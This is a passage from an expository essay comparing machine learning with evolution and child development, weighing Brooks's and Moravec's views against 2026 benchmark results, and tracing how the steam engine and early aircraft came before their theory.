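where θ is a small constant. If the new correction points the same way as the recent ones, this quantity is positive and the weight starts to learn faster. If the corrections keep reversing, as they do for an input that is only noise, the weight slows down until it barely moves.

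In Oak Lab's tests, NetworkIDBD learned the real pattern where noise overwhelmed ordinary gradient descent. The tests covered only a component, and the company has not demonstrated anything close to its goal of a trillion-parameter agent that learns and plans on 20 watts, the power a brain uses. Javed told Sequoia that just storing that many parameters would probably take more than 20 watts with current technology. Sutton's answer is that if hardware efficiency doubles every 18 months, it will improve a hundredfold in ten years. An agent that needs 2,000 watts today would then need only 20, and Javed believes the right algorithms could make a 2,000-watt agent possible now.

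Part of Sutton's plan resembles natural selection. A network starts with random parameters, but training gradually uses up that variety, and the network then learns new things poorly. Sutton and his colleagues showed that they could prevent this by regularly adding new units with random connections and letting further training determine which ones are useful. The new units supply variation, as mutation does, though gradient descent still makes most of the adjustments. If the plan succeeds without imitating people, it will have done so partly by borrowing from evolution.

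### What fits in a genome

Both Karpathy's zebra and Patel's objection raise the question of how much a genome can specify. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador examined this in his 2019 paper *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains*. He thinks AI researchers greatly overestimate how much animals learn. Spiders, for example, can hunt as soon as they hatch. One species of deer mouse digs a short burrow, while a close relative digs a long one with an escape tunnel, and mice of each species dig their own species' type of burrow even when raised by the other.

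But a genome is too small to list the connections in a large brain. The human genome has about three billion letters, which at two bits each comes to six billion bits, or 750 megabytes. (Patel's figure of three gigabytes is based on one byte per letter.) A human brain has roughly 10<sup>14</sup> synapses, the connections between neurons. Storing a single bit about each synapse would take about 17,000 times the genome's capacity. Recording which of 86 billion neurons each synapse leads to would take 36 bits per synapse, or about 600,000 times that capacity.

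The genome of Cotra's nematode is large enough to list all the connections between the worm's neurons. The list would take roughly 60,000 bits, and the genome holds about 200 million.

Zador argues that the human genome contains compact rules for wiring a brain. A rule such as "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" would specify billions of connections in a few words. He calls the need to compress the wiring this way the genomic bottleneck. The bottleneck also favours general designs, because a genome has no room for a separate solution to every problem an animal might face.

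Sergey Shuvaev, Divyansha Lachi, Alexei Koulakov and Zador tested this on artificial networks in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024). They gave each neuron in a large network a short binary label. A much smaller network, representing the genome, took the labels of two neurons and produced the strength of the connection between them. They trained the small network so that the large one would perform well before learning anything itself.

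A small network can generate the connections of a much larger one. Two fully connected layers of 1,000 neurons have a million connections between them, and ten binary digits are enough to label every neuron in a layer. A network that computes each connection from the labels of its two neurons, using 30 intermediate units, needs only 661 parameters, about 1,500 times fewer than the number of connections. Whether such a small network can produce useful connections depends on how regular those connections are.

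Shuvaev and colleagues found that they could compress several standard networks by several orders of magnitude, and that a network rebuilt from the compressed version could perform almost as well before any learning as a fully trained one. The rebuilt networks were also better at learning new tasks, but only on complex problems. This shows that a short code can carry a useful ability. It is weaker evidence about animals, because the researchers used gradient descent to find the code, and abilities like recognizing images are much simpler than what a zebra does.

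The small size of the human genome is also a reason not to treat pretraining as a close copy of evolution. The version of the Llama 3 language model that Patel discussed has 70 billion parameters, which take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. That is almost 190 times as much as a human genome can hold, so most of what pretraining puts into those parameters could not fit in the genome a baby inherits.

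### What a newborn brain has to learn

The bottleneck leaves open which abilities evolution builds in. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, argues that about 96% of the human brain by volume learns from scratch, including the cortex, which handles most perception and reasoning, and the cerebellum. He means that the signals these regions produce are useless to the animal at the start of life and become useful only through learning. Evolution still determines how the regions learn and how they connect to one another.

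According to Byrnes, evolution put most specific instincts into the remaining 4% of the brain, the brainstem and the hypothalamus. Circuits in these regions make an animal flinch, feel hunger, or turn towards a face. They also signal to the rest of the brain whether things are going well. A child therefore learns almost everything it knows, but what it tries to do depends on drives it didn't learn.

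Experiments with ferrets partly support Byrnes. When researchers redirected signals from the eyes to the part of the cortex that normally processes sound, that area developed responses to visual patterns, and the animals could use them to see. So at least some of the cortex seems able to learn from whatever input it gets. But a region can be flexible and still begin with useful structure, and many neuroscientists think the cortex has more built-in structure than Byrnes allows. Byrnes can attribute the zebra's running to the brainstem, so that example doesn't show which view is right.

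Quintin Pope, another AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that training an AI system is comparable to the learning an animal does in its lifetime, and that evolution is comparable to the work of the people who choose a network's structure, learning rule and reward. Evolution makes one small change to a lineage per generation, while each brain in that lineage changes continually throughout its life. Genes don't carry what an animal learned, so evolution selected ways of learning and things to find rewarding, and each animal had to learn the rest.

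Pope's comparison conflicts with Karpathy's because it makes pretraining more like childhood than evolution. The more of its knowledge an animal is born with, the better Karpathy's comparison fits relative to Pope's. Karpathy thinks much of what looks like learning in animals is the brain maturing. But his best example is running, and it is hard to find a comparable one for reasoning.

If Pope is right, engineers may already have replaced most of what evolution contributed to human learning with a learner that can be described briefly. Karpathy has published a program that defines a small language model and its training procedure in about 600 lines, although it relies on large software libraries. But nobody knows whether that learner is as good as the one evolution produced. Language models show only what it can do when trained on trillions of words written by people who had already learned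 to think. To find out how much depends on those words, we need to look at machines that learned without them.

### Learning without human examples

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, is the classic case. It had no pretrained model and no human games to imitate. Its programmers gave it the rules of chess, shogi and Go, and it began by playing random moves against itself. For each position, a network estimated which moves were promising and who was likely to win. A search used those estimates to look ahead and choose a better move. Training then adjusted the network's estimates to match the search's move choices and the result of the game. After four hours of training, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, then a leading chess program.

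AlphaZero learned chess quickly because it ran on powerful hardware, not because it needed little practice. It played 44 million games during training, which would take a person playing ten games a day about 12,000 years.

AlphaZero also had an exact model of how each move would change the board. DeepMind built MuZero in 2019 without giving it one, and it learned to predict the consequences that mattered for choosing moves. MuZero matched AlphaZero at all three games and also learned to play Atari video games. It is a counterexample to Sutton's claim to Sequoia that nobody in the field had built a system that learned a model of its world and then planned with it, though Sutton admitted that somebody might find one. Javed's narrower claim, that no system plans with abstractions it discovered for itself, is easier to defend, since MuZero plans one move at a time.

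Researchers have since moved beyond board games. In February 2025 Marco Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple described simulated cars that learned to drive among copies of themselves, with no pretrained model and no recordings of human drivers. The cars covered 1.6 billion kilometres, which would take a person 80,000 years at 20,000 kilometres a year, and beat the best earlier results on three standard simulated benchmarks. When the Sequoia interviewers mentioned self-driving cars as a success for simulation, Javed answered that engineers have to build the simulator and keep correcting it whenever it differs from the real world. Apple's simulated cars likewise relied on human knowledge of roads, although they learned without human examples.

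Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind automated part of the search for a learner, the work that Pope compares with evolution. Their October 2025 *Nature* paper describes a system that discovered its own reinforcement learning rule from the experience of many agents playing Atari games. The agents began without pretraining. The rule outperformed every human-designed rule on those games and also worked well on games not used to discover it. The researchers searched for the rule with gradients, so their method filled evolution's role without using its process.

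Claims that a language model learned to reason "from zero" can refer to a model that had already been trained on text. The Chinese company DeepSeek announced one such model, R1-Zero, in January 2025. It started from DeepSeek's V3 model, which had been trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. R1-Zero then learned by attempting problems and receiving a reward for correct, properly formatted answers, without worked solutions to imitate. Its average score on a competition for American high school students rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

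Absolute Zero, from Andrew Zhao and colleagues in May 2025, also removed human-written problems from training. One model invents programming puzzles and tries to solve them, and a computer runs the code to check the answers. For example, the model might have to predict a program's output or find an input that produces a given output. The trained model did better on average in coding and mathematics than similar models trained on tens of thousands of human examples. It too started from a pretrained model, one of Alibaba's Qwen series.

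Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which solved three problems at the level of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, comes closest to applying AlphaZero's method to mathematics. It trains on about 80 million formal problems, and software checks every proof. According to the *Nature* paper of November 2025, its network had first trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics and on human proofs. A language model also produced the formal problems by translating ones that people had written.

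Researchers disagree about how much the pretrained model contributes. In April 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning, giving each one many attempts at every problem. The models did better on a single attempt after reinforcement learning, but with hundreds of attempts the original models solved as many problems or more. A model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each try has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries. Reinforcement learning may therefore have mainly taught the models to reliably give answers that they could already reach occasionally.

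In June 2025 Rulin Shao and colleagues trained a Qwen model by rewarding its answers at random. Its score on a mathematics test still rose by about 21 percentage points, compared with 29 when they rewarded correct answers. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so training must have brought out something the model already had. The same method failed on models from other families, which suggests that the gain depended on what Qwen had learned in pretraining.

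In May 2025 Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia disputed the view that reinforcement learning adds nothing new. They reported that when they trained a small model for much longer and on more varied tasks, it solved some problems that the original model never solved, however many attempts they gave it. So reward can extend what a model inherits from human text. The result doesn't show that reward could replace the text, because this model was also pretrained.

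The machines that learned without human examples had a simulator or a set of rules, and their skills are narrow, while those that reason broadly all began with human writing. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, is trying to build a system that reasons broadly without learning from human examples. He left Google DeepMind in January to found the company Ineffable Intelligence (Kahn, 2026, *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*).

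### How much a child hears

Children depend on what other people say too, but they need far less of it. Stanford University's *We're emulating the brain* estimates that a child masters language by the age of six after hearing at most 65 million words, about 30,000 a day. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At about three-quarters of a word per token, that is more than 11 trillion words, about 170,000 times as many as the child heard.

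The comparison is unfair to language models in one respect, because they also learn law, medicine and dozens of languages. It also ignores everything a child sees and touches. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks text alone is too poor a source to learn from, has estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and that the eyes send the brain about two megabytes a second. The total is about 10<sup>14</sup> bytes, somewhat more than all the text Llama 3 was trained on. But what a child sees mostly changes little from one moment to the next, and blind children learn to talk nearly as well as others, so the amount of visual data can't explain much of the difference between how children and models learn language.

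Evolution could explain it by having given children innate priors, which are biases that make some patterns easier to learn than others. One way to test this is to train a general learner on only the data a child gets. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Professor Brenden Lake Zeroes In Where Machine and Human Intelligence Meet* recounts how Lake's team did this in 2024, using video from a head camera that a single child wore at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. Their model learned words from 61 hours of the video and the speech in it. It had no built-in knowledge of language or objects, and learned by associating words with what was in view when someone said them.

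The team then tested whether the model could match a word such as "ball" to one of four pictures. It was right 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. So a child could learn some early words without any special preparation for language. But these were common nouns for visible things, and the model didn't learn to speak or to understand sentences, the abilities for which the case for innate structure is strongest.

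BabyLM, an annual competition, tests the grammar and other language skills of models trained on limited text. The limit is 100 million words, roughly what the organizers think a child has met by the age of 13, or 10 million in a stricter version. In some tests, the model must choose between sentences such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". The 2024 competition received 31 entries. The winner, GPT-BERT, was trained both to predict the next word and to fill in missing words in the middle of a passage. In a separate contest for models that learned from images as well as text, no entry beat the models the organizers supplied for comparison.

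The organizers also found that entries that used more computation tended to score higher. Many of the models went through the same text repeatedly, so extra computation partly made up for having less data. A child can't replay all the language it has heard in this way. For 2025 the organizers limited entrants to ten passes through the text. They also added a track in which a model could learn by interacting with a teacher model. In most cases the teacher has been trained on far more language than any child encounters, so human data that the student never saw can still influence it indirectly.

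## Which abilities engineering has reached, compared with evolution's timetable

Animals could see and move for hundreds of millions of years before any of them could talk or do arithmetic. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used this order to work out which parts of intelligence are hard to build. He concluded in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990) that engineers should start with simple machines that sense and act in the physical world, and build everything else on top of them. He called this an empirical claim, and there are now many results to judge it by.

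### Brooks's timetable

Brooks dated the first single-celled organisms to about 3.5 billion years ago, the first fish to about 550 million, insects to 450 million, mammals to 250 million, and the immediate predecessors of the great apes to 18 million. He dated humans in roughly their present form to 2.5 million years ago, agriculture to 19,000, writing to less than 5,000, and expert knowledge to the last few hundred years. Archaeologists now date agriculture to about 12,000 years ago, which is still very late in this timeline.

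He inferred that language, reason and expertise are "all rather simple once the essence of being and reacting are available". He defined this essence as the ability to move around in a changing environment and sense it well enough to survive and reproduce. He thought this ability took most of evolution's time because it is much harder.

He was criticizing the AI of the time, which reasoned with symbols that people supplied. In a classic puzzle, a program had to find a way for a monkey to reach some bananas. People had already done the perceiving by giving the program a description of the boxes, the bananas and what was above what. The program would need a different description to work out whether the bananas were rotten, and it had no way to get one.

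Brooks instead built robots in layers, each connecting sensors to motors. Genghis, a six-legged robot weighing a kilogram, had a layer for standing up and another for walking without any sensing. Later layers let it adjust to rough ground, lift its feet over obstacles and follow people. Another robot, Herbert, wandered around offices collecting empty soda cans. The part that detected cans sent no signal to the arm, which began to reach when it detected that the wheels had stopped turning.

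Brooks considered a rival interpretation of his dates, that progress sped up because evolution had invented symbols. If so, engineers could skip the early stages and start with symbols. He rejected this interpretation because mobile robots that relied on symbols performed worse than his own. That was good evidence about mobile robots, but it was only weak evidence about machines that never move.

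Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, agreed that a surprising amount of behaviour needs no reasoning, but doubted that success with insect-like robots showed how to achieve higher abilities. His example was making tea for guests. Brooks's principles might explain pouring and stirring, but the host also has to work out how many cups to bring and whether the loaded tray will stay stable on the way to the parlour, and can't see the answer to either at that moment. In *Intelligence without Robots* (1993), the computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued that researchers didn't need robots, because operating systems and databases were also real environments in which they could study complete agents at much lower cost.

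### Does a long wait mean a hard problem?

By Brooks's own dates, about 84% of the history of life had passed before the first fish appeared. For most of that time life was single-celled, and single cells can sense chemicals and swim but don't have to solve anything like a robot's problem of crossing a room. His point still holds if we count only from the first fish, because evolution then took about 220 times as long to produce humans as humans have existed.

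But the time between two events doesn't measure the difficulty of the second. Animals may have had to wait for oxygen, and Hanson's locks show that the time each step took on a lucky planet may not reflect how hard it was. The last few entries on Brooks's list are products of culture, which can change without any change in genes. Their timing reflects how fast people learn from one another, and is little evidence of how hard it was to evolve a brain that could do so.

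Moravec (1991) reached a similar conclusion in *The Universal Robot* by comparing computers with people. He recalled that in the early 1970s programs could reason about as well as college freshmen, while the best robots took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. He estimated that an average computer was a million times better than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow areas such as chess, and a million times worse at perceiving and moving.

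Moravec's explanation was that our ancestors' survival had depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so large parts of the brain are efficiently organized for both. Abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old, and we are not very good at it. This is the usual explanation of Moravec's paradox. He had argued earlier, in *Robots That Rove*, that intelligence seems to follow from mobility, so mobile robots were the likeliest route to solving AI's hardest problems.

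Moravec and Brooks made different predictions, though. Moravec expected ordinary AI programs to keep improving at reasoning without bodies, and to be combined with capable robots between 2030 and 2040. Brooks predicted that machines would manage physical tasks like tidying a kitchen before advanced mathematics. A machine that can do the mathematics but can't tidy a kitchen therefore fits Moravec's forecast but not Brooks's.

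Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, thinks a skill's age is an inadequate guide to its difficulty. Basic communication is old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. For age to be a good guide, he adds, being better at the skill must also have greatly helped animals reproduce, which was not true of communication in species whose other members were not good at it. The amount of training data also matters, because a machine with plenty of data can make up for a worse way of learning.

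Erdil also explains that the paradox surprises us because we judge how hard a task is by how much people differ at it. Selection has removed most of the variation in walking and picking up a cup, so nearly everyone can do these tasks and they seem easy. Mathematics seems hard because a few people are many times better at it than others. He predicted in December 2024 that machines would take over much of mathematics and software engineering before the work of plumbers, surgeons and car mechanics.

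Brooks was less committed to copying evolution than his timetable suggests. A year after publishing it, he conceded in *Intelligence Without Reason* that evolution had patched its designs together, that they might be far from the best available, and that imitating them could therefore distract engineers.

### Mathematics and software

Erdil's prediction about mathematics has held up well. Tier 4, the hardest level of Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark, contains research-level problems. When Epoch launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gave a score of 98% for the new model of that name. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that Epoch measured 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems and declared the tier saturated, meaning its problems are now too easy to show differences between the best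 models.

The problems have definite, checkable answers. A high score therefore shows great skill at solving problems that mathematicians have chosen and stated, but not at deciding which problems are worth solving.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, rates models by the length of the software tasks they can complete half the time, measured by how long those tasks take a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. By May 2026, METR estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. An employer would want a success rate well above half, and the tasks are tidier than much of the work programmers do. Even so, the models reached this level of programming without first having to learn to control a body.

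### Unfamiliar games

Mathematics and programming have a large written record that a language model can learn from. ARC-AGI-3 is a better test of how a machine handles something new. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, describes it as a set of unfamiliar games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. People can solve all the games.

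Two very different scores for GPT-6 Astra circulated in September 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with another, the Provider Adapter. A harness is the software that passes the state of the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game, and it determines how much of the model's earlier work remains available. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations to fit the model's input limit.

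The harness greatly affects a model's score. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and its reasoning set to "none", 34 points more than with maximum reasoning on the standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar finding from July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but Sol completed all six with OpenAI's own harness.

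Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but Sol was tested on the standard harness, while Astra had an adapter that preserved its reasoning between moves. On the same harness, the improvement is from 7.8% to 62.7%. The 99.9% may still give a better idea of what Astra can do in normal use, since a person playing these games doesn't have to forget her reasoning after every move. But it can't be used to rank Astra against models tested without the adapter.

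According to ARC Prize, Astra also used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, so it was not winning by trying everything. It wrote down the mechanics of each game as logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track them. Brooks rejected a similar method because he thought a robot should observe the world directly instead of building a symbolic description of it.

A game suits that method, however, because it gives the player its exact state, without camera glare or dropped objects. ARC-AGI-3 shows that a machine can explore and learn new rules without a body, which Brooks's timetable gave no reason to expect. The benchmark doesn't test whether the machine could get the same information from a messy room.

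### Robots

Robots are much harder to test well. *X2Real* (2026) explains that trials on real robots include everything that makes the physical world difficult, such as noisy sensors, delays and the unpredictable effects of contact. But laboratories have few robots and test rooms, and their results are hard to reproduce because they use different equipment and procedures. Simulation allows many more trials but leaves out some of that difficulty.

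*RoboDojo* (2026) tests robot control with 42 simulated tasks and 18 tasks on real robots that researchers can operate remotely. The simulated tasks cover generalization, memory, precision, long sequences of actions and following open-ended instructions. A non-profit foundation keeps the leaderboard, so companies don't grade themselves. RoboDojo's developers consider recent progress in general-purpose robot control substantial, but they built the test because earlier ones relied on short, simple tasks that often needed much the same movements.

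A success rate on 18 tasks would still not show how well a robot would manage in a stranger's kitchen, where the cupboards, lighting and objects are all new. Nobody can yet compare robots with people or dogs as precisely as researchers can compare models using FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3.

Moravec's forecasts for specific dates offer a rougher check. He expected that by 2010 general-purpose robots would be able to clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals from fresh ingredients, and that a computer doing a billion operations a second would be enough to run them. He estimated that matching the whole human brain would take ten trillion operations a second. By Erdil's figures, a single AI chip now exceeds that at least tenfold. Yet in January 2026 the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan still asked, in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, whether we would "finally" have robots at home to fold clothes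 and load the dishwasher. Moravec thought moving and handling things was very hard, but he underestimated the difficulty. A lack of computing power can't fully explain the delay.

Engineering has done better at driving. Waymo began testing its cars on public roads more than 15 years ago, and Narayanan now considers self-driving cars much safer than human drivers. A car has to perceive a changing scene and react in time, which is a large part of what Brooks called the essence of intelligence. But a car has to avoid touching things, whereas a household robot has to handle objects that bend, spill and break.

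### Is age what makes a skill hard?

Narayanan denies that Moravec's paradox is a real pattern and attributes it to which tasks researchers find interesting. Many tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as judging how bright a picture is, and many are hard for both, such as predicting share prices, but researchers find neither kind interesting. If equal numbers of tasks were easy for both, hard for both, easy only for people and easy only for machines, we could not predict how hard a task was for machines from how hard it was for people. But if we left out the tasks that were easy for both or hard for both, every remaining task that was easy for people would be hard for machines.

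This is a strong objection to using Moravec's paradox as a general law. But it doesn't explain why there are any tasks that a one-year-old can do and a robot can't, which is what Brooks and Moravec wanted to explain.

Computer vision is a problem for their explanation. Vision is one of the oldest abilities in Moravec's account, and it used to be a standard example of the paradox. Yet machines became much better at recognizing objects around 2012, more than a decade before they could solve research-level mathematics problems. Most of the ideas behind the breakthrough dated from the 1980s. According to Narayanan, the missing step was using graphics chips. Researchers also needed large collections of labelled photographs.

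He suggests the important difference is between closed and open domains. A chess program can play millions of games and learn at once whether it won each one, but if a program writes millions of legal arguments, nobody can tell it quickly and accurately which are good. He therefore thinks superhuman reasoning in open-ended fields such as law and science is a myth. The results from later in 2026 contradict him less than they seem to, since FrontierMath has checkable answers and ARC-AGI-3 has fixed rules. But they show that closed domains are larger than one might expect from chess, and that a machine can work out the rules for itself.

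Other sceptics object to the models more than to the paradox. LeCun still calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026). He objects to learning from text alone, and high scores in mathematics don't refute that objection. Expansión reported the same month that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed that Astra is AGI. A test made of games could not show that it is.

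Brooks was wrong about the order in which engineers would have to work. In 1990 he wrote that "typed input and output are no longer of interest", but machines have since learned mostly from typed text. People with bodies wrote that text, so he may still be right that reasoning had to originate in creatures that could see and move. But engineers didn't have to follow the same order, because they could train machines on what those people had written.

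His claim that acting in the physical world is harder than it looks has held up better, at least for handling objects, though perhaps not for the reason he gave. People have written down much of their reasoning and photographed much of what they see, but they have recorded almost nothing about the forces their fingers exert when they fold a shirt. If robots improve quickly once somebody collects or simulates enough of this data, as computer vision did after 2012, then the obstacle was missing data. If they don't, the hundreds of millions of years that animal movement took to evolve will look more like a measure of how hard the problem is.

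## Inventions that came before their theory, and inventions that came after

Engineers got machines to reason without following evolution's order, but they may have to follow another order, in which theory comes before invention. Many people assume that nobody can build an intelligent machine until somebody has worked out what intelligence is. We can test the general form of this assumption by looking at how much the inventors of older devices understood when they succeeded. They almost always understood part of why their device worked, but not all of it. A theory here is a general explanation of why a device works that lets someone calculate how a changed version would behave.

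### The steam engine

Thomas Newcomen, an ironmonger from Dartmouth, had an engine pumping out a mine near Birmingham by 1712. Ferguson says in *The Origins of the Steam Engine* that nobody clearly understood how such an engine turns heat into work until about 1860. Because of this gap of almost 150 years, people often cite the steam engine as an invention that came before its theory.

But Newcomen's engine depended on a different piece of science, the understanding of air pressure. Steam, which did almost no pushing itself, filled a cylinder beneath a piston. A spray of cold water then condensed the steam, leaving a partial vacuum, and the air above pushed the piston down. This pulled down one end of a pivoted beam and raised a pump rod at the other end. The first cylinder was 21 inches across, so half of normal air pressure pushed on the piston with a force of about a ton and a quarter.

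The discovery that air can push so hard was fairly recent, and it began with a practical problem. According to Howes in *The origins of the steam engine*, Giovanni Battista Baliani found in 1630 that a copper siphon would not work above about 34 feet, and asked Galileo why. In 1644 Evangelista Torricelli concluded that the weight of the atmosphere pushes a liquid up into an empty space until the two weights balance. Otto von Guericke later pumped the air out from under a piston and used the atmosphere to lift 1,200 kilograms. In 1690 Denis Papin published a design in which condensing steam emptied the cylinder. Ferguson calls this work "an indispensable prerequisite" of Newcomen's engine. *Innovation and Technological Diffusion* likewise treats the steam engine as a remarkable exception to the view that science did little for early invention.

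In an earlier essay, *Why wasn't the steam engine invented earlier*, Howes doubts that the science was necessary. In 1615, almost three decades before Torricelli's work, the French engineer Salomon de Caus described a fountain powered by the sun. Hot air and steam pushed water out of copper vessels by day, and the vessels sucked up more water as they cooled at night. De Caus wrongly attributed the suction to nature's horror of a vacuum. Thomas Savery's pump of 1698 relied on much the same effect and had many uses, and Howes thinks somebody could eventually have developed an engine like Newcomen's from it.

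Inventors could perhaps have built an atmospheric engine without understanding air pressure, but nobody did. The false theory that nature abhors a vacuum was good enough for building a fountain, but it didn't predict that suction can raise water only about 34 feet. Two inventors who hoped to drain mines by suction in the 1630s and 1640s discovered this limit only when they reached it. Someone who knows that air presses with about 15 pounds on every square inch can calculate the limit, as well as the greatest force air can exert on a piston, before casting the cylinder.

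We don't know how much of this Newcomen had read. Grace's Guide says it is hard to imagine that he was unaware of Papin's work, but also quotes Marten Triewald, a Swedish engineer who lived in England at the time, as saying that Newcomen knew nothing of Savery's. Triewald also reported that the cold spray began as an accident, when water leaked into a hot cylinder and the piston came down so hard that it smashed the cylinder's bottom. Newcomen then had to work out what had happened from the damage.

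In 1763 James Watt repaired a teaching model of Newcomen's engine. Each spray of water that condensed the steam also cooled the whole cylinder, and the next charge of steam had to heat it up again. In 1765 Watt realized that he could condense the steam in a separate chamber and keep the cylinder hot. He patented the separate condenser in 1769, and his engine did twice as much work per unit of fuel as the best Newcomen engines. Watt had careful measurements of how much heat steam carries, but he had no theory of how much work an engine could get from that heat.

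Sadi Carnot, a French engineer, provided one in 1824. He argued that the most work anyone can get from a given amount of heat depends only on the temperatures between which the engine runs. In its later form, his result limits the fraction of heat that can become work to

1 − *T*<sub>c</sub>/*T*<sub>h</sub>,

where *T*<sub>h</sub> and *T*<sub>c</sub> are the temperatures of the steam and the condenser, measured from absolute zero. For steam at 100°C and a condenser at 30°C, the limit is 1 − 303/373, or 19%. Watt's engines managed perhaps 3%. Carnot still believed that heat was a fluid which the engine did not use up, and physicists corrected this around 1850. He was explaining a machine that had already been at work for more than a century.

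### Does improvement stop without a theory?

The economic historian Joel Mokyr (2007), in *The European Enlightenment, the Industrial Revolution, and Modern Economic Growth*, calls what people know about why a technique works its epistemic base. Trial and luck can produce an invention even when this base is narrow, but improving the invention is then slower and costs more. Someone who knows why a device works can adapt it to new uses and knows which changes would waste time. Mokyr also makes the stronger claim that without a wider base the whole Industrial Revolution would have "ground to a stop".

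The steam engine supports the weaker claim. Newcomen's basic design survived for about fifty years, until Watt, without a radical change.

The steam engine counts against the stronger claim, because it kept improving long before anybody could use thermodynamics. John Smeaton, an English engineer, methodically tested the proportions of Newcomen's engine and found better ones. Watt doubled its efficiency. Richard Trevithick in England and Oliver Evans in the United States built high-pressure engines around 1800. From 1811 the mines of Cornwall published monthly reports comparing how much water their engines raised per bushel of coal, and engineers copied the best designs. By the 1840s the average engine in the reports did roughly three times as much work per bushel as in 1811, though hardly any engineer had read Carnot.

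Mokyr can answer that an epistemic base includes more than theory. He counts lists of reliable facts, such as Henry Beighton's 1718 table of the cylinder width an engine needed to raise a given amount of water. By that definition, the Cornish engineers were widening their base every month. But the definition also makes his claim hard to test, because people who improve a device nearly always record something about it. British watchmaking may be an exception. *Bottom-up or top-down* notes research showing that its productivity rose continuously in the eighteenth century without any major invention.

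Thermodynamics did eventually matter to engine design. Rudolf Diesel designed his engine in the 1890s by trying to get as close as he could to Carnot's limit on efficiency, and comparing pumping engines probably would not have led anyone to that design.

### Why flapping machines failed

Moravec used flight to argue that nature's success shows what engineers can do. Others use it to argue that engineers should ignore nature's methods, and still others that engineers must learn nature's principles. The history of flight gives some support to all three arguments.

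For centuries, would-be flyers copied the most visible feature of bird flight, flapping wings. Leonardo da Vinci drew machines with wings for the pilot to flap, and many people after him built such machines. They failed partly because of size. A bird twice as long in every direction weighs eight times as much but has only four times the wing area, so each square foot of wing must carry double the load. People are heavier than any flying bird, and their chest and arm muscles are a much smaller part of their weight. Orville and Wilbur Wright ran into a similar problem as boys. In *The Early History of the Airplane*, they recall that their toy helicopters flew worse the larger they built them, and that they did not know doubling the size required eight times the power.

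A flapping wing holds a bird up and drives it forward with the same motion. Around 1799 the English landowner George Cayley proposed separating these functions, with a fixed wing for lift and another device for thrust. He had no theory of lift, but most successful aircraft since have followed his plan.

Flight also had to wait for lighter engines. Octave Chanute, an engineer who had collected the records of earlier attempts, said in his introduction to Wilbur Wright's lecture *Some Aeronautical Experiments* (Wright, 1901) that the lightest steam engine of fifteen years before had weighed 60 pounds per horsepower. That was too heavy to get a pilot off the ground, however good the aerodynamic theory.

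### What the Wrights measured

The theory of the time was misleading for designing a wing. Mathematicians had derived one formula from Newton's mechanics by treating air as separate particles that strike a surface. It made the force on a flat surface proportional to the square of the sine of its angle to the wind. At 5 degrees, the formula gives less than 1% of the force on the same surface when it faces the wind squarely, which is roughly a tenth of the true force at 5 degrees. Another theory treated air as a fluid without friction and predicted no drag.

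Builders therefore relied on measurements, which they put into an equation of the form

*L* = *k V*<sup>2</sup> *S C*.

Here *L* is the lift in pounds, *V* the wind speed in miles per hour and *S* the wing area in square feet. *C* depends on the wing's shape and angle. The Wrights took it from tables by Otto Lilienthal, a German who made many glider flights before dying in a crash in 1896. The constant *k*, known as Smeaton's coefficient, is the force in pounds that a one-mile-per-hour wind exerts on one square foot of surface facing it. Its accepted value was 0.005.

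According to NASA, the Wrights designed their 1901 glider to lift 250 pounds, including a pilot, in a wind of 15 miles per hour, but it could barely lift its own 100 pounds. According to another NASA account, the actual lift was a third of what the data predicted. The brothers worked out from their flights that *k* should be about 0.0033, close to the modern value of 0.00326. Correcting *k* lowers the predicted lift by about a third, which accounts for only half of the shortfall, so the rest had to come from the wing.

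In the autumn of 1901 the Wright brothers built a wind tunnel to find out. Their balance compared the lift on a small metal wing with the force of the same wind on flat plates, so errors in the wind speed or in *k* would cancel out. Wright and Wright report tabulating nearly 50 shapes, at angles from zero to 45 degrees in steps of 2½. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission counts 38 models, and adds that Lilienthal's tables were largely correct. The brothers had applied his numbers to a wing of a different shape. Their 1901 wings were 22 feet long and 7 feet wide. For 1902 they built longer, narrower wings, about 32 feet by 5, which their tests had shown to be better.

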